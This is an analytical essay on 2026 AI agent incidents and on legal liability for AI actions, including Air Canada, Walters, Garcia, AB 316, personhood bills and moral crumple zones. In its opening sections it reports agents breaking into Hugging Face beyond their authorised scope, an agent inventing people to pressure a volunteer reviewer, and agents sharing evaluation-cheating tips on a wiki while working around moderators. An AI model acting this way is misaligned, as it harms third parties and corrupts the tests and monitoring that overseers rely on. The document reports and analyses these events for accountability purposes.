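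In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward had said of the system, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Seth made a similar remark about a case involving Anthropic. The investigators' findings make Woodward's description hard to defend. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness, and one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Outsiders can't check the exact wording of the instructions because OpenAI has not published the prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

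Alexander's account needs some adjustment too. An agent that cares only about its own task should not sacrifice it for others, but many agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Alexander does allow for a second kind of goal, repeating whatever earned rewards in training. OpenAI says it trains its models to work together when they have a tool for doing so, and that this training probably carried over to the message board.

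OpenAI's report supports both sides. Newport could point to 27 June, when a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Alexander could point to OpenAI's finding that cheating became more common during the training that produced the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded cheating.

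Impossible tasks also mattered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A careless test designer could have caused this, but we would also expect it from a system that keeps looking for a way to succeed when the permitted way doesn't work.

OpenAI calls the break-in "an outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. It also reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and control program its customers get. This is good evidence that the set-up matters, though the experiments are preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself. A hundredfold drop may still leave many incidents. If these safeguards cut the rate from one run in 20 to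 one in 2,000, a company handling a million such runs a day would still have 500 incidents daily.

The outside investigators couldn't say whether the break-in was an outlier, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of a wider pattern. Other incidents give some evidence about whether it was part of one.

### The incidents at the AI Security Institute and on a German wiki

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem while people were arguing about the word "rogue". AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. A human reviewer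 rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything.

Alexander's forecast fits this incident fairly well. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, so the problem was not confined to OpenAI's models. Newport's explanation, that OpenAI grew reckless while trying to catch up with Anthropic, can't account for an incident at a government institute with no product to sell. But the broader claim about careless set-ups is well supported. AISI blames its own open internet access, the lack of live monitoring, and faulty prompts that made the task appear to some agents to have no permitted solution. The prompts don't fully explain the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

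The results also differed between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. If the set-up were the whole explanation, we would expect the incidents to be spread more evenly. But the comparison is rough, because the runs weren't independent (some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind) and the other models may have been less capable.

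In July, Alexander asked whether the AI would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way in. One of OpenAI's agents did consider emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the message board first, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed the email as social engineering. Two weeks later, Mythos 5 was inventing people to deceive a stranger. So what an agent does in one incident is a poor guide to what a different model will do in another, even when both are trying to finish a hacking task.

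AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought it was in a fictional scenario. AISI also says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Both break-in attempts came from hacking tests with the safety filters off, so they are weak evidence of how an agent that books travel or processes loans would behave.

The German case happened before the break-in but became public only in September. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a nearly abandoned programming wiki to swap tips on cheating in their evaluations. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others, which looks like goal-directed behaviour rather than a fixed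 habit.

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and called it a case of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed. This makes the break-in look less like an outlier, and partly answers Alexander's question about how many such incidents the public hadn't heard of. It is weaker evidence that the problem will spread, because the agents came from the same company and may have had similar training. Newport could fairly count it as another failure of supervision at OpenAI.

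The three incidents are also evidence against relying on containment alone. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls won't be enough to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. AISI's agents didn't need a flaw in their containment, and anyone could edit the wiki. But supervision did help when a person stopped the malicious code, and OpenAI says that its automatic reviewer, which it had not used in the test, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs the company examined.

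### The hazard without the disputed words

Much of the disagreement was over what "rogue" means. Woodward said the system had not gone rogue, because it was still working on its assigned task. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the system was "definitely rogue" in the sense that it did something clearly unintended. He didn't claim that it had developed malicious goals.

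Samuel Hammond, whom Astral Codex Ten cites, uses a stricter definition, under which an AI that breaks rules is misbehaving but is truly rogue only if it has escaped from its servers and is acting to evade human control. OpenAI's agents don't meet that definition. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the break-in an early example of an AI that has "gone rogue", but notes that the models kept running on OpenAI's own computers. Hammond's distinction is useful for choosing a remedy, because OpenAI could stop these agents by switching off its machines, but that would not stop a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

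People can also call a machine rogue without blaming it. Hobbhahn called the system rogue and still held OpenAI responsible: "You're building the AI. You have to be able to contain it."

If we apply the method of elimination and ban "rogue", "wanted" and "only predicts", we can still describe what happened. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of copies of programs that could find and exploit weaknesses in computers. Training had made the programs more likely to take actions that led to a passing score, including some that OpenAI never meant to reward. Many of the tasks had no permitted solution, and when one approach failed, the programs issued commands for another. Some of those commands broke into the computers of a company that wasn't part of the test, and OpenAI didn't find out until about a week later. Something similar could happen wherever a capable agent can't finish its task by permitted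 means, can reach other people's systems, and has nothing checking its commands before they take effect.

Newport and Alexander could probably both accept this description, but they would still disagree about how often such things will happen in ordinary work. Researchers could test this by giving agents office jobs in a sealed copy of the internet, with customers' safeguards switched on and some jobs impossible to finish within the rules. For example, an agent might have to get an invoice approved by Friday when the only manager who can approve it is away until Monday. If Newport is right, the agents will nearly always report that they can't do it. If Alexander is right, some will forge the approval, and they will do so more often the more their training has rewarded finishing the job.

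## Can a company avoid liability by saying that the machine decided, or that it only predicts?

Suppose a company's AI office agent forges a manager's approval, and a supplier ships machinery that nobody there meant to order. The company refuses to pay, saying that "the machine decided" to place the order. The developer adds that its model only predicts text. Whether either reply would work depends on what the supplier has to prove, and most of the rules that could apply don't depend on a state of mind.

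*Negligence* makes people pay for harm they cause by taking less care than a reasonable person would. *Strict liability* makes them pay however careful they were, as when someone keeps a tiger and it escapes and injures a neighbor. *Product liability* makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. To decide whether a design is defective, American courts usually consider whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks. *Mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind, such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness, that most serious crimes require.

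Only mens rea concerns a state of mind, and it must be the defendant's. A few civil claims, such as fraud, also require one. An AI system can't be the defendant because it lacks *legal personhood*, the status of having legal rights and duties. Companies have that status without having minds. Gervais and Nay explain in *The Phantom Agent* that American courts convict companies of crimes by attributing to them what their employees knew or intended.

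Even where intent matters, courts often judge it by a person's words and conduct. In Lucy v. Zehmer, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had only been joking. The court enforced the sale because a reasonable buyer would have thought he was serious. American statutes also allow software to form a contract that no human has reviewed. So the supplier has a good claim if the company had set up the agent to place orders, whatever happened inside the agent.

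### "The machine decided"

The best-known attempt to blame a machine is Moffatt v. Air Canada. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Another page of the website correctly stated that customers had to apply before flying, and Air Canada refused him the discount. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812 in damages and fees.

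The case became famous for the phrase "separate legal entity", which was the tribunal's summary of Air Canada's position on its chatbot. The passage that the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman quotes from the decision begins "In effect, Air Canada suggests". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, reproduces a BBC article that attributes the phrase to the airline itself. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and the tribunal complained that the airline never explained why.

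The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website. It found the airline negligent for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Barry Sookman thinks Air Canada might have defended itself better by showing how it had trained and tested the system. He also mentions a report that the chatbot didn't use AI, which would make the case a weak guide to how courts will treat language models.

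An American appeals court applied this principle as early as 1972, when it held an insurer to a policy that the insurer's computer had renewed. The court reasoned that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. Sookman's textbook on computer law similarly says that people are responsible for their tools because a tool has no volition of its own.

A company is responsible for what its agent does whether a court compares the agent to a tool or to an employee. The company could argue that a modern agent may have something like volition, and that its user is therefore no longer responsible for it. But employees have volition, and employers are still liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work.

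The comparison with employees could leave companies a defense, because an employer may not have to pay for harm an employee caused while doing something for themselves, like a delivery driver who borrows the van to visit a friend and hits a cyclist. A company could similarly argue that an agent acted outside its job when it attacked computers nobody had told it to touch. Gervais and Nay reply that the scope of an agent's job depends on its instructions, so a company that gives it a broad task such as "get the best terms available" takes on more of the risk.

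California Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted through the bill AB 316 and in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law was a precaution, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no case in which such a defence had succeeded.

TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared that courts would read it as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final law addresses this concern by expressly allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The injured person still has to prove every part of the case.

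Suppose a pharmacy chain tells an AI agent to cut delivery times. A pharmacist has to approve each new prescription, which takes hours, but repeat prescriptions need no approval. The agent starts relabelling new prescriptions as repeats, and a patient becomes seriously ill from two drugs that no pharmacist would have let her take together.

In California, AB 316 bars the pharmacy chain from arguing that the AI agent acted on its own. The chain can still argue that the patient would have fallen ill anyway, that the doctor who prescribed both drugs should share the blame, or that no reasonable pharmacy could have foreseen the relabelling. This last defence rests on the same facts as the barred one, since nobody told the agent to relabel anything and nobody expected it to. If a court accepts it, the patient loses her negligence claim, as she would have if the chain had successfully blamed the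 agent.

Much depends on how the court describes the risk. Hardly anyone would have predicted that the agent would relabel prescriptions, but it is much easier to predict that an agent will find a way round a check that slows it down, especially since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not each step that led to it, which favours the patient. The chain would also weaken its own case by stressing the agent's independence, because a company that hands prescriptions to a system that makes its own plans has more reason to expect surprises.

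Gervais and Nay argue that experiments are making it harder for companies to plead ignorance of how agents behave. In 50 trials, they asked an agent to build a small web server and obstructed it with missing software, blocked files and other faults. The agent almost never just repeated a failed command, and it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents bluffed about budget limits that weren't in their instructions. Gervais and Nay think a company may be reckless if it knows agents behave in these ways and puts one into a hospital without safeguards. Courts also sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

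These experiments are modest. Claude Code designed and ran them, and did the first evaluation, with little human guidance. Building a web server is also very different from handling prescriptions. But a pharmacy could run the same kind of test on its own agent, and if it didn't, the patient's lawyer can ask why.

### "It only predicts"

OpenAI won Walters v. OpenAI, a defamation case about a false statement by ChatGPT. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters, who had nothing to do with the suit, sued OpenAI.

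In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and in this conversation ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the document he had linked to. The judge found that a reader in his position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Riehl soon found out that the answer was false and never published it. Because Walters counted as a public figure, he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. He couldn't show even carelessness, and he hadn't suffered any loss.

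The fact that ChatGPT predicts text helped OpenAI only indirectly. Such systems make mistakes, and OpenAI had warned people about them, which made the accusation less believable. The judge also refused to treat releasing an error-prone system as negligent in itself, because that would have amounted to strict liability. She did not rule out holding someone responsible for what such a system writes.

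So the ruling offers less protection when readers believe a false answer and act on it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers had cancelled contracts after reading false AI-written search results about legal action against the firm. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg provisionally ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about who funds Campact, a German campaign group. German law doesn't require proof of fault for such an order, so the court didn't have to decide what xAI or Grok knew or intended.

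*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin 2024), written while Walters's case was pending, rejects the comparison between a chatbot and a careless journalist, because a journalist is supposed to check sources before publishing and a language model doesn't work that way. The paper proposes comparing the chatbot to a product with a defective design instead. The developer would then have to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and keep fixing problems. A warning wouldn't excuse a careless design, although it might still affect whether a reader like Riehl believed the answer.

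In 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot in the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and others, alleging that they had designed a product that was dangerous for children and lacked adequate safeguards. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech.

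In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, writing that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Describing the model as merely stringing words together therefore counted against the company. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, and she accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

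In that ruling, the judge assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as judges do at this early stage. She refused to let the defendants appeal at once. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court will make a final decision in this case about whether a chatbot's output is speech.

The argument about speech also weakens another defence. Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Gervais and Nay point out that when a chatbot writes the text, there may be no other person who posted it. A company that calls the output its own speech makes it even harder to argue that the text came from someone else.

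American courts have traditionally distinguished products from information. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people had fallen seriously ill after relying on a book about mushrooms, and an appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. A developer would like a court to treat a chatbot's answers the same way. Gervais and Nay think courts are moving towards examining how companies design software to influence people, for example by keeping users talking, but they warn against reading too much into Garcia's case.

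The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products newly placed on the market from 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this too difficult to prove, a court can presume a likely defect or causal link, which the manufacturer then has to disprove.

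According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to behave in unexpected ways should also remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Manufacturers escape liability if they prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but member states can remove this defence in some circumstances.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss like Moffatt's or damage to reputation like Walters alleged. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025, which leaves much of the rest to national law.

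An AI company has an incentive to describe its models differently in different lawsuits. When authors sue for copyright infringement, it helps to say that a model learns from books much as a person does. When someone has been hurt, it may help to say that the model only predicts. Showing that a company has been inconsistent in this way requires both statements from the same company, and some familiar examples don't count because they came from judges. Judge William Alsup compared the models to a "reader aspiring to be a writer" in his June 2025 ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic, a copyright case, and the judge in Garcia's case stressed that a model strings words together.

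A company that says its model "learns" and also that it "predicts" might not be contradicting itself, since "learns" can describe training and "predicts" can describe what the trained model does. The choice of words would matter less under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, which would let a company claim that its use of copyrighted books was fair only if it took reasonable steps to prevent copying, such as filters that block long passages from the training text.

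### Rules that require intent or an agreement

Price-fixing is a harder case. American competition law forbids rival firms to agree on prices, but it allows a firm to charge a high price on its own, or to watch a rival's prices and match them.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program was designed to increase its own profit and had access to past prices, but the programs couldn't communicate. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one undercut the other, a price war followed, and then prices gradually recovered.

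Suppose two petrol stations use programs to set their prices, and each makes $1,000 a day while both prices are high. If one undercuts the other, it makes $1,500 that day. The other station's program then cuts its price too, and both make $600 a day until prices recover. The first station gains $500 on the first day but loses $400 on each day of the price war, so even a two-day war leaves it $300 worse off. A program can learn this by trial and error and keep its price high. Drivers then pay as much as if the owners had secretly agreed to fix prices, though the owners made no agreement and may not know why their prices are so high.

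Stephanie Assad and colleagues found some evidence of this outside simulations, in a study of German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both seemed to have adopted pricing software, but not if only one had. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how they set prices.

Saying that the programs "colluded" wouldn't make the firms liable, because the law requires an agreement between the firms themselves. Saying that the programs only calculate doesn't help drivers or station owners either. Recent cases have depended on what people did. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, because licensing it did not in itself restrain competition. The US Justice Department had a stronger complaint against RealPage, which it accused of using landlords'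 confidential data to help them keep rents high, and RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 325, is aimed at pricing software that competitors share, so it probably wouldn't cover two stations whose separate programs learned to avoid price wars.

Ayres and Balkin offer two ways of dealing with rules that require a state of mind. One is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other is to disregard intent and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably. For the petrol stations, the presumption would establish an intention to keep prices high, but not an agreement. The second approach fits better because a court or regulator could ask whether the owners had tested how their software responds to a rival's price cut, and whether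 they kept using it after they saw the result. Legislators would probably have to change competition law first.

Ayres and Balkin begin their argument for objective standards by explaining why the law ever considers what a defendant actually thought. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person accused of making threats had some awareness of how threatening the words were. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet about lawful things for fear of a mistake. A program has no such fear, and Ayres and Balkin conclude that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

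The threat of lawsuits can still frighten developers, even if it can't frighten programs. A company might make its chatbot refuse to discuss any living politician, and users would lose true answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't protect a malicious lie merely because listeners want to hear it. That is a good reply about lies, but it barely addresses the true answers that an anxious developer would block. Their standard of reasonable care may limit the problem, since a developer wouldn't have to prevent every error.

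Gervais and Nay separate three questions that people tend to confuse. *Status* concerns whether an AI system can hold rights and duties. *Attribution* concerns who the law should treat as having acted when the system does something. *Governance* concerns how to control the risks, for example with audits. If an AI agent orders machinery for a company, a court can attribute the order to the company without giving the agent any legal status.

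Ayres and Balkin say that today's AI programs don't have intentions in the way that humans do, while Gervais and Nay say that some AI conduct should be treated as intentional for particular legal purposes. Their disagreement is mostly about how to use the word "intention". Both pairs would hold people and companies responsible for an AI agent's conduct, and neither would make the agent a legal person.

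The remaining disagreement is about how much a person must have known. Where a rule requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose, Ayres and Balkin would ask only whether the people behind the program acted reasonably. Gervais and Nay want criminal punishment to depend on what those people were aware of, and would use civil claims or regulatory penalties for most harm. Their caution seems right where prison is at stake, because otherwise an engineer who made a careless mistake could receive a sentence meant for deliberate wrongdoing. Gervais and Nay suggest that legislators could instead make it a crime to deploy a system in a way that creates an unjustifiable risk, much as existing laws punish people who recklessly endanger others even if nobody gets hurt.

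### Laws that deny AI sentience or personhood

Some American legislators have started by trying to define the legal status of AI. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and deny them legal personhood. An AI system could not marry, own property or serve as a company director, and any attempt to hold it liable would be void.

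The bill would make "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm, even if someone had misused the system. Developers and manufacturers would be liable for defects, but not for misuse alone. Owners would have to supervise any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and report incidents that caused death or serious injury. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not reduce anyone's liability. Parent companies would be liable only in special circumstances, such as when they had deliberately left a subsidiary with too little money to pay damages.

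Claggett wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind" (Evans, 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*). But the proposal's liability rules would work without its declaration about sentience. If legislators deleted the declaration, an AI system still couldn't own anything or pay damages, and owners and users would still be responsible. The law already separates sentience from legal personhood, since dogs feel pain but, unlike companies, are not legal persons.

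The declaration also doesn't settle which human or company should pay. The bill counts anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" a system as an owner, so a developer could be responsible for misuse as an owner under one clause and excused as a developer under the next. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the legislature's official summary, notes that the bill defines "emergent properties", meaning behaviour that nobody specifically programmed, but never uses the term. The bill therefore has no special rule for such behaviour, which is when a company is most likely to blame the machine.

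TechNet told legislators that the definition of AI was too broad and that the new liability rules posed "an existential risk" to developers. It said that product liability law already covers defective designs. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University agreed that the definition, which would include spellcheckers and satnavs, was too broad, but said that product liability generally doesn't cover software. Because animals are sentient and nobody lets them make important decisions, he also proposed replacing "sentience" with "consciousness", which would not change who is liable.

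The Ohio House of Representatives lists three committee hearings for *House Bill 469*, the last in November 2025. A year later, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that legislators were running out of time. Bills lapse if they haven't passed when the two-year session ends in December.

Other states have gone further with narrower laws. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah banned AI personhood between 2022 and 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. Tennessee followed in April 2026. The Tennessee law's sponsors were worried about robot chief executives and chatbots on ballots, according to Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). They had proposed that machines should not count as "persons" or as "life", but the enacted law defines only "person",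 according to FastDemocracy's summary.

Several state bills have failed or are at an early stage. Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* reports that the bill's sponsor said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. The state's House passed the bill 94 to 2, but it stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Missouri's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act died when the 2026 session ended, according to the legislation tracker Ungovr. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel has proposed a law that would prevent AI from being considered a person or used to avoid criminal liability, as James (2026) describes in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

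The Regulatory Review's article objects that such laws fix an answer to an open scientific question. It accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but cites a survey in which the median estimate among 582 AI researchers was a 25% to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the laws and bills has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review. The article proposes that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that legislators reconsider them if a body such as the US National Academies reports a major change in the evidence.

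This is a fair objection to the Ohio and Missouri bills, which make claims about what AI systems are like inside. It is weaker against Tennessee's law, because who counts as a legal person is a political choice, as it is with companies. The article also goes too far in saying that these laws close the question permanently, since a later legislature can repeal them. Courts may also intervene. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it interferes with the courts' work.

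The article warns that if the law declares AI non-sentient, officials may stop looking into whether it is. Its example is a 1996 rule against using federal disease-control money to promote gun control. The rule didn't ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%. The comparison is loose, because the AI bills don't deal with research funding. Still, legislators would gain very little by taking that risk, since they can stop companies from blaming their software without declaring it non-sentient.

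California's AB 316 blocks that excuse without any claim about sentience. New York has also legislated about what chatbots do, with a law signed in October that prohibits a dozen features of companion chatbots when they talk to children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). From January 2027 the state's attorney general can sue developers that break the law, and a court could order them to pay damages or shut the chatbot down. Eight other states sued OpenAI the month New York's law was signed, alleging under ordinary consumer protection law that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. They can win without proving anything about what ChatGPT understands or feels.

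## Who gets blamed when a machine is said to have decided?

Courts usually hold a company responsible for what its software does. But newspapers, employers and juries also assign blame, and they often blame someone or something else. Blame can shift from the people who designed and manage a system to the worker who operates it. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed for an automated system they had little control over. Blame can also shift from a company to its product, as when a bank tells a customer that "the AI decided" to refuse a loan. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a company that evaluates AI systems, named this *moral outsourcing* in 2018.

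A company can attribute the same decision to a machine when talking to one audience and to a person when talking to another. For example, a bank could tell a customer that its AI refused the loan, then tell a regulator that a loan officer had approved every refusal.

### The person nearest the controls

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can absorb blame in a similar way, except that this protects the technology. One of her cases is the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

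At about four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down and backup systems started, as designed. But a relief valve that had opened to release pressure jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. The backup water couldn't get through because someone had tested some valves two days earlier and left them closed. Nothing in the control room showed that they were closed.

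The operators also had no direct gauge for the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. With alarms going off, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press report said that the operators had turned a minor accident into a major one because they couldn't tell what was happening in the reactor. It added only at the end that the plant's design made this hard to tell. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

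Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that "human error" generally means the operator's error and leaves out the errors of designers and managers. The plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe was giving trouble and had kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to cut corners when testing the valves.

The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, is a harder case because the pilots could have saved the plane. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The plane slowed until its wings no longer held it up. At one point its nose was so high that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the stall warning came back. American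 news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of this kind because they iced up.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine could deliver radiation while indicating that it hadn't. The New York Times attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake". Elish gives two reasons why the technicians weren't blamed. First, they had no way of knowing anything was wrong, apart from patients' complaints of pain. Second, the public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

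Elish selected a few well-known accidents, so they don't show how often operators get blamed unfairly. They do suggest that in a new case we should check what the operator could see, what they could have done about it in the time they had, and who set those limits.

### Tempe and Key Largo

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to monitor the car's systems and take over in an emergency. A video from inside the car showed her looking down until just before the impact, and police later said she had been streaming a television show. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and wouldn't rule out charges against the driver.

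Two months later the National Transportation Safety Board said in a preliminary report on the software that the car had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The Volvo's own automatic braking would probably have stopped the car in time, according to a news report that Elish cites, but the Volvo's safety features were off whenever Uber's software was controlling the car.

Elish wrote before the case was over. In 2019 prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. In its final report, the safety board named her inattention as the immediate cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is driving.

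All the criminal blame fell on Vasquez, the person in the seat, as Elish's concept would lead us to expect. But Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, since she only had to watch the road and brake. People are bad at this kind of job, though, which reduces her share of the blame. Elish cites research showing that pilots generally become less aware of what is happening as automation increases, and that people do badly when they suddenly have to take over in an emergency. Uber chose a design that depended on someone staying alert for hours with almost nothing to do.

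Jurors in a case against Tesla had to quantify how the fault was divided. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went straight through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

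Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the automatic speed control. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to rely too much on Autopilot and let them use it on roads it wasn't designed for. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal.

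The verdict only partly fits Elish's concept. McGee could have kept his eyes on the road and his foot off the pedal, so he wasn't helpless, and the jury also found fault with the technology. But under Florida law each party generally pays only its own share of the compensation, so the 67% of fault assigned to McGee reduced what Tesla owed by about $86 million. In a case like this, a company saves $1.29 million for each percentage point of fault it can shift to the driver.

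Tesla's own publicity had promoted the automation while leaving responsibility with the driver. Elish quotes Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, saying in 2015 that drivers could "almost" take their hands off the wheel but must not, because they were still responsible. A company that says both things can take credit when the automation works and blame the driver when it fails.

### When a person has to approve what an agent does

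Many companies promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person checks what an AI agent does. This can be an effective safeguard. In the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. The reviewer could read the code and had the power to refuse it.

Suppose a clerk has to review 1,200 of an agent's payments in an eight-hour day, which gives her 24 seconds for each. She sees a one-line summary and two buttons. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, catching 90% of those would be very good work. At that rate, in a year of 250 working days, she will review 300,000 payments and approve 30 of the 300 fraudulent ones, and the company's records will show her name next to all 30.

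The clerk's employer could have predicted those 30 mistakes before she started, though nobody could have predicted which payments they would involve. She approved each fraudulent payment, but that doesn't explain why there were 30. The number depends mostly on how often the agent goes wrong, how much the clerk can see and how many payments she has to review, and she chose none of these.

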